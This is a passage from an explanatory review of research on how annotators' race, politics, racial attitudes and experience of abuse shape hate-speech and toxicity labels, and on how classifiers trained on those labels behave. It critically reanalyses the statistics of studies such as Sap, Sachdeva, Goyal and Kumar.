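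White annotators were more positive about the first two tweets, and non-white annotators were more positive about the third. Larimore and colleagues suggest that white annotators may have missed some of the nuances. A simpler possible explanation for the police tweet is that annotators rated different parts of the same sentence, which reports both bad news (the detention) and good news (a meeting held in response to the incident).

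These gaps are unusually large because the researchers chose each example from the 20 tweets in its topic with the most disagreement between the two groups. They picked the tweet that best matched their statistical result. Each average also comes from only a handful of people. The topic names are open to question too, because the researchers chose them by interpreting lists of words that the model produced. The most distinctive words in the topic they named "Police Brutality" include "teacher", "nicki" and "pride".

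Goyal and colleagues also found large gaps in both directions. On 12.4% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because each average came from only five ratings. If the ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 and two panels of five come from the same population, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63. The averages will then differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Annotators agree more closely than this on many comments, so chance could explain many of the large gaps but probably not all of them. Comparing two panels from the control pool would give a proper baseline.

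Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with 49.5% of the comments on which the two pools' averages matched exactly. The researchers had chosen about two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning Black or LGBTQ people, so the 71% is less striking than it looks. The 49.5% is better evidence that the pools agreed more easily when a comment did not mention identity.

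One of the most divisive comments sarcastically predicted that people would call a gunman mentally ill, rather than a terrorist, because he was white. All five control annotators found it toxic, and none of the five African American annotators did. The ratings were reversed for a comment pointing out that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was Black and the victims were white. If raters overall were evenly divided, two random panels of five would split this completely on about one in 500 comments by chance, so a single example proves little. But several of the published examples fit the same pattern, with the control pool objecting to sarcasm about racial double standards and the African American pool objecting to insinuations or insults about Black people.

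Among comments that the two pools rated very differently, the control pool judged about 1.6 times as many toxic as the African American pool did. A project that added African American annotators to catch more toxic comments would catch some it had missed, but it would also clear some it had flagged.

### Models trained on each pool

Goyal and colleagues then trained a copy of BERT, a widely used language model, on each pool's ratings. They tested the three models and Perspective API on artificial sentences, on HateCheck, a published set of hate-speech test cases, and on other comments from the news platform. The table shows each model's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

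| Test | Control model | African American model | LGBTQ model | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.974 |

No pool produced the best model for every purpose. Of the three new models, the one trained on African American annotators' ratings did best on the news comments and worst on HateCheck, while the LGBTQ model did the opposite. Some of these differences could come from chance variation in training, since there was only one model per pool. The tests' correct answers also did not come from pools chosen by identity, so a model that accurately learned a minority group's view could score lower for it. Goyal and colleagues make this point and suggest that test data should be labeled with whose judgment it represents.

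The researchers also checked whether the models mistook harmless comments that mentioned an identity for toxic ones. The control model did relatively badly with the words "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The African American model did better with "muslim" but worse with "gay" and "queer", whereas the LGBTQ model did better with all four. Labels from one minority group therefore can't replace labels from another.

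The differences between the models' scores resembled those between their annotators' ratings. One comment listed homicide figures by race and stressed that Black people were only 13.2% of the population. The control model gave it a toxicity score of 0.18, and the African American model gave it 0.39. Another comment sarcastically started from the premise that all Black people are the same. The control model scored it 0.56, and the African American model scored it 0.25. A platform that removed comments scoring above 0.5 would delete the sarcastic comment if it used the control model, but not if it used the African American model. It would keep the comment with the homicide figures under either model.

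### Separating the comment from the annotator

A comment may get low ratings because it is mild or because its annotators rarely give high ratings. With about four annotators per comment, as in the Berkeley corpus, a simple average cannot separate these possibilities. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used an item response model, which researchers also use to correct for strict examiners in writing tests.

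The corpus's ten questions covered matters such as whether a comment was disrespectful, insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence, and whether it was hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers. The model predicts how likely an annotator is to choose one answer rather than the next milder one, such as "agree" rather than "neither agree nor disagree":

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

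Here pₖ is the probability of answer k and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the answer one step below it. The other terms are:

- θ, the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ, the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide, so a high answer to that question takes a more hateful comment than a high answer about insults does.
- α, the severity of the annotator. The word comes from exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. A severe annotator here is one who needs a more hateful comment before choosing a higher answer.
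- τₖ, the difficulty of reaching answer k from the one below it.

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, and the question and step both have a difficulty of 0. For an annotator with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 1. The odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, so the annotator would choose the higher of the two answers 73% of the time. An annotator with a severity of 2 would choose it only 27% of the time, because the right-hand side is then −1. The two may well answer differently, but the model does not have to treat either answer as a mistake.

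The model can estimate severity only if annotators' work overlaps. Each annotator therefore rated 20 ordinary comments, which a few others also rated, and six from a reference set that many people rated. If someone usually answers one step lower than others on shared comments, the model estimates that person to be severe. When that person calls a new comment neutral, the model scores the comment as somewhat more hateful than that answer would normally indicate. In practice, software estimates all the values together by searching for those that make the actual answers most probable.

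Individual annotators can differ widely. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ratings from ten people who each judged whether the same 3,000 comments about immigration were racist. The most lenient called 379 of them racist and the strictest called 1,575. A different kind of item response model sorted the ten into two groups with distinct views of what was racist, using only their answers, not their race.

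Kennedy and colleagues' model gives each annotator a single severity across all comments, so it cannot represent someone who reacts strongly to attacks on Black people and weakly to attacks on white people. As a quality check, the researchers also removed annotators whose answers fitted the model badly. This will have caught careless workers, but it could also have removed some people whose reactions depended heavily on which group was targeted.

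### Reactions to comments about one's own group

Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether severity depends on the target. They began with a single reference-set comment that told a Black woman to shut up and called her dumb. Black annotators rated it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, although some of these differences passed only a loose statistical test. The groups gave similar answers about whether it called for violence. The insult was blatant, so the racial gap is not confined to ambiguous texts. The memes in Williams and colleagues' study also divided people over how offensive they were.

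For a broader test, the researchers fitted separate models to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 of comments targeting white people, keeping the difficulty of the questions the same in both. This gave two severity estimates for each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds of comment. The researchers call the difference between the two estimates the annotator's lean. A positive lean means that the annotator gives higher ratings to comments targeting Black people than to equally hateful comments targeting white people.

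The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. This means a typical Black annotator's odds of choosing a higher answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people. For a typical white annotator, the odds were 0.97 times as high, so the target made almost no difference. Any error in aligning the two models would shift every annotator's lean by the same amount, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than either median.

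According to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, comments scoring between −1 and 0.5 on the hatefulness scale are neutral or ambiguous. A lean of 0.35 is about a quarter of that range, so it could easily change the classification of a borderline comment but not of an extreme one.

Leans varied widely within both groups, and many Black annotators leaned towards comments about white people. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested annotators one at a time, most showed no significant lean. These tests could have missed real leans, because each annotator rated only 26 comments and few of those concerned any one group. Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. Being Black was only weakly correlated with being liberal, non-religious, female or queer in this sample, so those traits are unlikely to explain the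 racial difference.

Finally, the researchers compared eight racial categories at once, using 55,603 annotations of comments that targeted someone's race. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators all gave significantly higher ratings to comments about their own group. The results for white and Black annotators are strong (p = 0.0001 and 0.0007). Those for Asian and Middle Eastern annotators (both about 0.02) are weaker than they look, because with eight tests there is a fair chance of getting one such result by luck. Latino annotators showed no significant effect, although there were many of them. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that this group may vary more in how its members respond to such comments.

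### Which words divide white annotators and annotators of colour

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, a May 2026 reanalysis of the corpus, looked for the wording behind these differences in 44,813 annotation records for comments that targeted people of colour. The researchers represented each comment as a list of numbers based on its words, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They then tested whether the link between a comment's wording and its hate-speech score depended on the annotator's race.

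White annotators and annotators of colour mostly gave high and low hate-speech scores to the same kinds of content. In both groups, slurs, calls for killing and comparisons with vermin went with high scores, while praise and thoughtful discussion of race went with low ones. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern. For white annotators, high scores were more closely tied to explicit violence, talk of disease and accusations of racism. For annotators of colour, they were more closely tied to emotional commentary about race and to Spanish-language content, including arguments within Latino communities.

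This fits the idea that white people notice blatant racism and miss subtler kinds, but the evidence is fragile. When the researchers repeated the analysis using different numbers to represent the words, they again found a small difference between the groups, but most of the themes changed. This time, high scores among white annotators went with words about argument, universities and medicine. Only the Spanish-language theme appeared both times. It is also the easiest to explain, since annotators who read Spanish can recognise insults that others cannot.

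A more serious problem is that the score can't show disagreement between annotators. Each comment has one hate-speech score, which combines the answers of everyone who rated it, as a member of the Berkeley team explained in *hatespeech 3-class column*, a Hugging Face discussion of the dataset. One comment had four annotators, whose 40 answers produced a score of 0.46. If a white annotator and a Black annotator disagreed completely about that comment, both their records would still show 0.46.

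The reanalysis therefore could not compare how the two groups rated the same comment. It reports that white annotators gave slightly higher scores on average, but this may only mean that the comments in their records had slightly higher scores. The themes could also reflect which comments each group received, or which comments its members identified as targeting people of colour. Repeating one score for several annotators also makes the results look more certain than they are. Analysing each annotator's own ten answers, which are in the public dataset, would be a much better test.

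### Mentioning a group and attacking it

Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity ratings between African American annotators and the control pool, but Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black annotators were more sensitive to comments about Black people. One likely reason is that Goyal and colleagues selected comments that mentioned Black people, which might insult them, defend them or complain about how others treat them, while Sachdeva and colleagues selected comments that annotators had identified as targeting Black people.

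If Black annotators rated 100 insults against Black people 0.3 points higher than other annotators did, and 100 angry complaints about racism 0.3 points lower, the average gap across all 200 comments would be zero, even though the groups disagreed about every one. The divisive comments in Goyal and colleagues' data show much the same pattern. Larimore and colleagues' example tweets also show gaps in both directions, but the gaps don't divide between insults and complaints in the same way.

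The studies differ in other ways that could matter. They asked different questions, and Goyal and colleagues screened their annotators more heavily and included people of colour in their control pool. Their ratings are public, however, so anyone could sort the comments by target and see whether a gap appears.

The own-group effect also helps distinguish between the explanations that psychologists have proposed. Knowing more about the history of anti-Black racism could make Black annotators more sensitive to comments about Black people, but it cannot explain why white annotators gave higher ratings to comments about white people. A wish to defend one's own group or past experience as a target could explain both results.

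## The annotator's political views and racial attitudes

Race cannot explain why annotators of the same race often disagree about a racist post. Sap and colleagues therefore measured race, political leaning and attitudes in two studies of US annotators. When posts expressed prejudice against Black people, annotators' racial attitudes predicted their ratings much better than their race. The same attitudes only weakly predicted ratings of posts in African American English and posts with swearing.

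### Seven attitudes and fifteen posts

In the first study, 641 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the same 15 posts. The site's workers are mostly white and lean liberal, so the researchers admitted only Black workers, white liberals and white conservatives. The final group was 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing. The researchers kept the categories separate, so no anti-Black post contained a swearword. The anti-Black posts also contained no slurs or threats. One writer asked why there was no white history month, and another disliked Black doctors and called this a preference. The writer of one AAE post mocked adults who still get excited about Jordan trainers.

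After rating the posts, participants answered questions on seven attitudes. The table shows how strongly political leaning and each attitude correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts.

| Measure | What a high score means | Offensiveness | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Denies racial inequality or resents minorities' demands | −0.513 | −0.574 |
| Harm of hate speech | Thinks offensive language harms minorities | 0.451 | 0.528 |
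| Free offensive speech | Thinks people should be free to say offensive things | −0.394 | −0.467 |
| Altruism | Values equality and social justice | 0.380 | 0.441 |
| Empathy | Tends to share other people's feelings | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Traditionalism | Values obedience, self-discipline, elders and customs | −0.206 | −0.237 |
| Language purism | Dislikes mistakes in grammar and spelling | −0.154 | −0.167 |
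| Political leaning | Conservative rather than liberal | −0.374 | −0.441 |

Annotators' racist beliefs accounted for 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 33% in racism ratings. Political leaning accounted for 14% and 19%. Race mattered far less. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for white annotators (d = 0.301). Because so few participants were Black, this is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.10, or 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Women rated the posts as more offensive (d = 0.321) and more racist (d = 0.341) than men did.

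An ordinary annotation project would probably find weaker correlations. Leaving out white moderates made the sample more politically divided than usual. The researchers also averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which removes much of the noise in a single label.

### Lenient about racism, strict about swearing

Attitudes hardly predicted ratings of the AAE posts. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated them as slightly more racist (r = 0.089), and the link with conservatism (0.076) narrowly missed significance. No attitude predicted how offensive annotators found these posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly (d = 0.14). Sap and colleagues had expected higher ratings from annotators who were white, conservative or traditionalist, who held racist beliefs, or who were purists about language. They tested these five predictions on ratings of both racism and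 offensiveness without correcting for the number of tests, and one significant result in ten is little more than chance would produce.

Different attitudes predicted how offensive annotators found posts containing swearing. Traditionalists (r = 0.252), conservatives (0.171) and language purists (0.106) found them more offensive than other annotators did. Racist beliefs made no significant difference to these ratings, and no attitude predicted annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were.

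The same annotator can therefore be lenient about one kind of text and strict about another. On these figures, someone one standard deviation above average in traditionalism would rate the anti-Black posts about 0.21 standard deviations less offensive than average, and the posts with swearing about 0.25 more offensive. The Berkeley corpus's item response model, which gives each annotator a single severity score, might treat this person as roughly average. A classifier trained on this person's labels would tend to remove more posts with swearing and fewer racist ones.

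Attitudes can also pull in opposite directions within one task. For Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, 43 annotators in the UK labelled posts for sexism and misogyny. Compared with moderate scorers on each scale:

- Annotators who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, which favours tradition and cultural conservatism, had about 14 times the odds of calling a post sexist.
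- Annotators who scored high on social dominance, a preference for hierarchies between groups, had about a fifth of the odds.
- Annotators who scored high on hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism has disadvantaged men, also had about a fifth of the odds.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism is associated with a protective kind of sexism, which could make people quick to object to attacks on women. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Annotators with very high authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from moderate scorers, and agreement among all annotators was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02). An apparent difference between men and women was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

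### A test closer to ordinary annotation

In Sap and colleagues' second study, which used more posts and fewer annotators than the first, 173 people gave 3,171 ratings of 571 posts from existing hate-speech datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. To keep the task short, the researchers measured each attitude with the one question that had best predicted ratings in the first study.

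Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a regression coefficient of −0.131) and less racist (−0.185). Those who thought hate speech harmful rated the posts as more racist (0.154). Political leaning, race and gender had no significant effect, but this study had far fewer annotators than the first and may have missed real effects. The results still suggest that racial attitudes are the more dependable predictor.

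The AAE results were stronger this time. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive (0.143) and more racist (0.206) than liberals did. The gap was larger for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed (0.465 for racism). The researchers suggest that some annotators may consider any mention of race racist. But the AAE posts in this study could also contain swearwords and slurs, which the first study excluded, so conservatives may have been reacting to those words rather than to the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who speak or understand AAE, or telling annotators which dialect a post is probably written in (dialect priming).

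*Are we chasing ghosts?* reanalyzed this study to see whether ratings of a post formed opposing clusters, rather than comparing average ratings. Gender was significantly related to this kind of split, but race was not. Women's ratings were more divided than those of randomly chosen groups of the same size, which a comparison of men's and women's averages would not show.

### Whose ratings Perspective API resembled

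If a popular classifier reflects some annotators' attitudes more than others', those attitudes can affect research far beyond the original dataset. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

Sap and colleagues collected Perspective's toxicity scores for their 571 posts in October 2021. They divided annotators into high and low scorers on each attitude, and also by race, gender and politics. They then measured how strongly Perspective's scores correlated with each group's ratings. The table gives the main differences, all for racism ratings.

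| Posts | Group Perspective matched more closely | Difference in r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Annotators high in racist beliefs | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| AAE | Women | 0.22 | below 0.001 |
| AAE | Language purists | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| AAE | Traditionalists | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| AAE | White annotators | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The differences for racist beliefs and for race both missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated only weakly with the ratings of either group of annotators, at 0.29 for those high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. When the researchers used offensiveness ratings of the same posts, they found no significant difference for any attitude or identity. Of all 80 comparisons, 13 had p-values below 0.05, whereas chance would produce about four, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to tell which.

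Sap and colleagues say that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators with racist beliefs do. Correlations cannot establish this because they measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how high the scores are. Halving all of Perspective's scores would have left the correlations unchanged. The correlations may also have a statistical explanation. If annotators low in racist beliefs gave nearly every anti-Black post a high rating, their ratings would vary little, which would tend to lower their correlation with Perspective's scores. The researchers describe the comparison as a pilot study.

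### Stereotypes about the group in the post

Sap and colleagues' scale measures beliefs about racial minorities in general, but annotators may think well of one group and badly of another. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 US adults about eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. About half the participants were Democrats and half Republicans. They rated a typical member of each group on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The researchers averaged the first three ratings into a warmth score and used the intelligence rating to measure competence.

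Participants then read 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, and decided whether each post met a short definition of hate speech. The researchers had chosen posts that earlier annotators disagreed about. For each extra point that participants gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech and had 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

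The effect on labels is small. Going from the lowest competence rating to the highest would raise the number of hate labels by about 23%, so someone who would otherwise label three of the seven posts about a group as hate speech would label 3.7 on average. Still, the design has an advantage over Sap and colleagues' studies because every participant judged posts about all eight groups. The statistical model could therefore account for some people labeling more posts as hateful regardless of the group.

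Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the 27,665 Gab posts from which they had taken the 56. Trained psychology students had labelled these posts, and the majority was less likely to vote "hate" when a post mentioned a group stereotyped as more competent. The researchers had no questionnaire answers from these students, so they measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name was associated with words about competence in Wikipedia text.

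The students' training could explain the reversal, since it stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. They were also mostly young, educated and liberal. But the posts may also have differed. The survey had equal numbers of posts about each group, whereas Gab users may have posted more hateful remarks about groups they considered incompetent. The students' labels would then follow the stereotype even if the students were impartial. The survey is therefore better evidence about annotators' own stereotypes than the students' labels are.

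### Agreement within and between political groups

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets to test whether political views divide annotators into camps. In one, 726 people rated the offensiveness of 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The other was a sample of 5,000 comments from Deepak Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset, with ratings from 803 people.

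The table compares Krippendorff's alpha within each political group with a similar measure of agreement between that group and everyone else.

| Group | YouTube: within | YouTube: with others | Toxicity: within | Toxicity: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.283 | 0.258 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.185 | 0.237 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 0.292 | 0.266 |

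Democrats and independents agreed among themselves only slightly more than they agreed with others, and Republicans slightly less. Political affiliation is therefore a weak predictor of whether two people will give the same comment the same label.

The differences between the three groups are not reliable either. Pandita and colleagues removed annotators who scored very low on a measure of agreement with others. In the toxicity data, this removed three Democrats, two independents and 12 of the 232 Republicans. Alpha among Republicans then rose from 0.185 to 0.307, slightly higher than in the other two groups. Removing people who disagree is bound to raise agreement, but the size of the change shows that a few annotators can make a whole political group look divided. In the YouTube data, Republicans still had the lowest alpha after similar filtering. Pandita and colleagues ran many tests without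 correcting for multiple comparisons, and they warn readers not to treat the p-values as ordinary tests of significance.

Annotators of the YouTube comments also predicted what people with other politics would find offensive. Independents predicted Republicans' ratings better than Democrats did (agreement of 0.163 against 0.127), and Democrats' ratings better than Republicans did (0.183 against 0.140). All four figures are low, so asking one group to rate on another's behalf would be risky. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Illusory Interparty Disagreement* that partisans agree on what hate speech to censor but do not realise it.

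One YouTube comment insulted Democrats and predicted that they would soon count abortions as Covid deaths. Of the annotators who rated it, 78% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats called it offensive. Black and white annotators, by contrast, tend to react more strongly to comments about their own group. The YouTube comment is a single example with few annotators, however, and people may care less about insults to their party than to their race.

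These weak political divisions are compatible with Sap and colleagues' correlation of −0.441 between conservatism and racism ratings. Sap and colleagues averaged ratings of five posts on one topic, and their sample left out white moderates. Pandita and colleagues compared individual labels on comments about many topics. If conservatives are stricter about swearing and more lenient about racism, their differences from liberals will partly cancel out in a collection that contains both kinds of comments.

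Differences can also cancel out within a political group. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets using models that give each annotator a personal baseline. In the Berkeley corpus, political ideology had no clear effect on its own, but it did in combination with age. Older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The models are designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, so they could have missed a modest effect of ideology.

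### What adjusting for attitudes does to race

Adding racist beliefs to a model that predicts ratings from race will usually change the race coefficient, as adding quiz scores did in Nelson's study of historical knowledge. With one attitude in the model, the change follows a simple equation:

total race coefficient = remaining race coefficient + (a × b)

Here a is the difference in attitude between Black and white annotators, and b is the link between attitude and rating among annotators of the same race. Sap and colleagues did not report this calculation, but we can estimate it from the correlations in their first study. In standardised units, the total coefficient for being Black rather than white is about 0.10 when annotators rate the offensiveness of anti-Black posts. Black annotators scored lower on racist beliefs (a = −0.19), and racist beliefs went with lower ratings (b = −0.51). Multiplying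 these gives about 0.10, so the remaining race coefficient is close to zero. However, the study had only about 80 Black participants, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

The same calculation gives a similar result for politics. Adjusting for racist beliefs shrinks conservatism's coefficient for racism ratings from −0.44 to about −0.07. Adjusting for politics barely changes the coefficient for racist beliefs, from −0.57 to about −0.52. Conservatives who reject racist beliefs would therefore rate anti-Black posts much as liberals who also reject them do.

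One interpretation is that attitudes mediate the effect of race on ratings. Growing up Black in the United States may make someone less likely to deny racial inequality, which may in turn lead to higher ratings. Race would then still matter, even if its coefficient fell to zero after adjusting for attitudes. Replacing white annotators with Black ones would still be expected to raise offensiveness ratings for these posts by about 0.26 points on the five-point scale, so the total coefficient is the relevant one for that recruiting decision. The adjusted coefficient estimates how much ratings would differ between Black and white annotators with the same beliefs.

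Attitudes and ratings could also share a cause. For example, learning about racism at school might make students less likely to deny it and, separately, better at noticing it in a post. Changing their attitudes would then not change their ratings. Psychologists have found some evidence that historical knowledge contributes to gaps between groups, but Sap and colleagues did not measure that knowledge.

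Something that affects both racist beliefs and ratings can also distort the race coefficient after adjustment for those beliefs. For example, a Black annotator and a white annotator may have equally low scores on racist beliefs. The white annotator may have reached that score through unusually good teaching about racism, which also raised their ratings, while the Black annotator may have reached it without such teaching. Comparing the two would understate the effect of being Black, because the teaching raised only the white annotator's ratings.

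### Attitudes that nearly repeat the rating question

Another problem is that a scale may measure almost the same judgment as the rating it predicts. In one anti-Black post in Sap and colleagues' study, the writer dismissed anti-Black racism as no big deal because Italians had once received similar treatment. The racist-beliefs scale includes a question about whether discrimination against minorities is still a problem in the United States. People who answer no largely agree with the post, so they are unlikely to call it racist. In another post, the writer complained about not getting government benefits just for being white, and the scale has a related question on whether minorities have gained more economically than they deserve.

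Some of the −0.574 correlation may therefore arise only because people do not call their own opinions racist. The correlation is useful for predicting labels, but it explains little about why annotators chose them. The order of the questions could also have strengthened the correlation, because participants rated the posts before they answered the attitude questions, and some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to match their ratings.

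Maurer and colleagues' analysis of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data contains a more extreme case. Across three subsets of the data, only two annotator characteristics consistently predicted toxicity ratings on their own: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Someone who wants a comment removed has already more or less judged it toxic. Adjusting for that answer would shrink nearly any effect of race, because the comparison would be between people who had already reached similar verdicts on the same comment.

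Overlap cannot explain everything, though. The empathy scale does not mention race or speech, yet it had a correlation of 0.286 with racism ratings of the anti-Black posts. Maurer and colleagues also randomly split the annotators in another of their datasets, who came from several countries, into two halves. In both halves, how much annotators valued protecting others from harm was linked to their toxicity ratings. Racist beliefs also predicted ratings in Sap and colleagues' second study, whose anti-Black posts came from a different source. That result is not fully independent of the first study, because the researchers had chosen the attitude question for how well it predicted ratings there.

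Researchers could reduce the overlap by measuring attitudes weeks before the rating task and leaving out posts that resemble items on the scale. They could also check whether racist beliefs predict ratings of a post about Black doctors as accurately as ratings of a post that denies racism. To test whether attitudes cause ratings, they would have to change some annotators' beliefs and compare their later ratings with those of a control group, which none of these annotation studies did.

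## The annotator's own experience of racism and abuse

Two annotators of the same race may give the same answers on a scale of racist beliefs even though one has received racist messages for years and the other has received none. If that difference affects how they read a post, neither a demographic form nor the scale will show it.

### Experience inside and outside a group

People outside a group can also learn from experience. A white moderator who has spent years reading racist forums may recognise a coded phrase that a Black annotator who avoids such forums would miss.

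Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that members of the same group judged posts very differently. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research. Each annotated 100 posts containing a slur against their own group that some members have reclaimed, using it among themselves as a sign of friendship or pride. For each post, the annotators decided whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from −0.06 to 0.25 across the three slurs and two kinds of author, which is close to chance.

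Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history contributed to the differences. Some of the relevant experience was ordinary. For example, one annotator took a tweet's joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another found it meaningless. But Chance and colleagues did not measure experience and compare it with the labels, so they cannot say how much of the disagreement it explains.

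Belonging to the targeted group does not always make annotators stricter, either. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from people inside and outside the group each text was about. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and content about Asians as less toxic. The result for Black people is the reverse of what Sachdeva and colleagues found in the Berkeley corpus. *ModelCitizens* suggests that Americans have become more sensitive about some groups and overestimate the harm to them. Alternatively, members may recognise more harmless uses of language because they have more experience of how people in their group talk.

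### How researchers measure experience

The simplest way to learn about annotators' experience of abuse is to ask them. *ToxiREX* asked about toxic language they had received or seen. One annotator of the German comments reported receiving an "average" amount but said they had seen none. Perhaps this person took "seen" to mean abuse of other people. "Average" is also hard to interpret, because it depends on whom people compare themselves with.

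Other researchers select people whose background makes relevant experience likely, such as immigrants or activists, or ask annotators to recall their experiences before or during the task. These methods capture more than experience. Selecting by background partly selects by identity, activists have studied the subject and hold strong views on it, and asking annotators to recall discrimination may hint at the answers the researchers hope for.

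### Targets and witnesses of online abuse

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* is by far the largest study to ask about experience. In it, 17,280 people in the United States rated 20 comments each. Deepak Kumar and colleagues took the comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, favouring ones likely to divide people, and had five people rate each one. Participants answered "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "moderately toxic" or above as toxic.

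After rating the comments, participants said whether they had ever seen similar comments on the sites they used (77% had) and whether they had ever been the target of any (29% had). The table shows how these experiences and some other characteristics changed the odds of calling a comment toxic, with everything else in the model held constant.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
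| Has been a target | Has not | 1.48 |
| Has seen similar comments | Has not | 0.78 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |

If someone who had never been a target called five of the 20 comments toxic, a similar person who had been a target would call between six and seven toxic. This difference is modest but larger than the one between racial minorities and everyone else.

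Annotators who have been targets of abuse tend to rate comments more strictly, and those who have witnessed it tend to rate them more leniently. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with others who might be hurt, while witnesses compare each comment with worse ones they have seen. Most targets have presumably seen such comments too. Multiplying the two odds ratios gives 1.16, so someone with both experiences would be only slightly stricter than someone with neither.

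The order of the questions weakens these results. Participants described their experience after rating the comments, and the questions asked about comments "similar to" the ones they had just read. People who found the comments mild might have been more likely to say they had seen similar ones than people who found them vile. That would produce an odds ratio below 1 even if seeing abuse had no effect on anyone's ratings. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may have influenced the answers.

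The questions also covered abuse of every kind, so a white man whom strangers insulted over a video game would count as a target. Earlier surveys found that minorities and other people face similar rates of online harassment, although minorities more often think race was the reason. The odds ratio of 1.48 therefore relates experience of abuse in general to ratings of toxicity, and is little evidence of whether people who have faced racism are better at recognising it.

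*Are we chasing ghosts?* applied its test for opposing clusters of ratings to part of the same data. People who had been targets scored 0.03 and African American annotators 0.21, where 0 means that a group does not stand apart. The two analyses are compatible, because targets could be slightly stricter about many comments without forming a separate cluster on any of them.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether tailoring a classifier to individuals predicted their preferences better than tailoring it to demographic groups. They looked for the cut-off in Perspective API's toxicity scores that best matched which comments participants did not want to see. A single cut-off for everyone was right 37% of the time. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups reached 44% at best, when the researchers divided people by age, and personal cut-offs averaged 68%.

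The personal figure overstates how well personal cut-offs work, because each was set using one person's 20 answers, and people who objected to nothing automatically got a cut-off that removed nothing. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people in the same demographic group want quite different things. Experience may be one reason, but the researchers did not test cut-offs based on it.

### Activists and amateurs

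Goyal and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Zeerak Waseem compared feminist and antiracist activists with amateurs recruited without any selection criteria. The amateurs were more likely than the activists to call content racist or sexist, the opposite of what might be expected if being a target makes people stricter.

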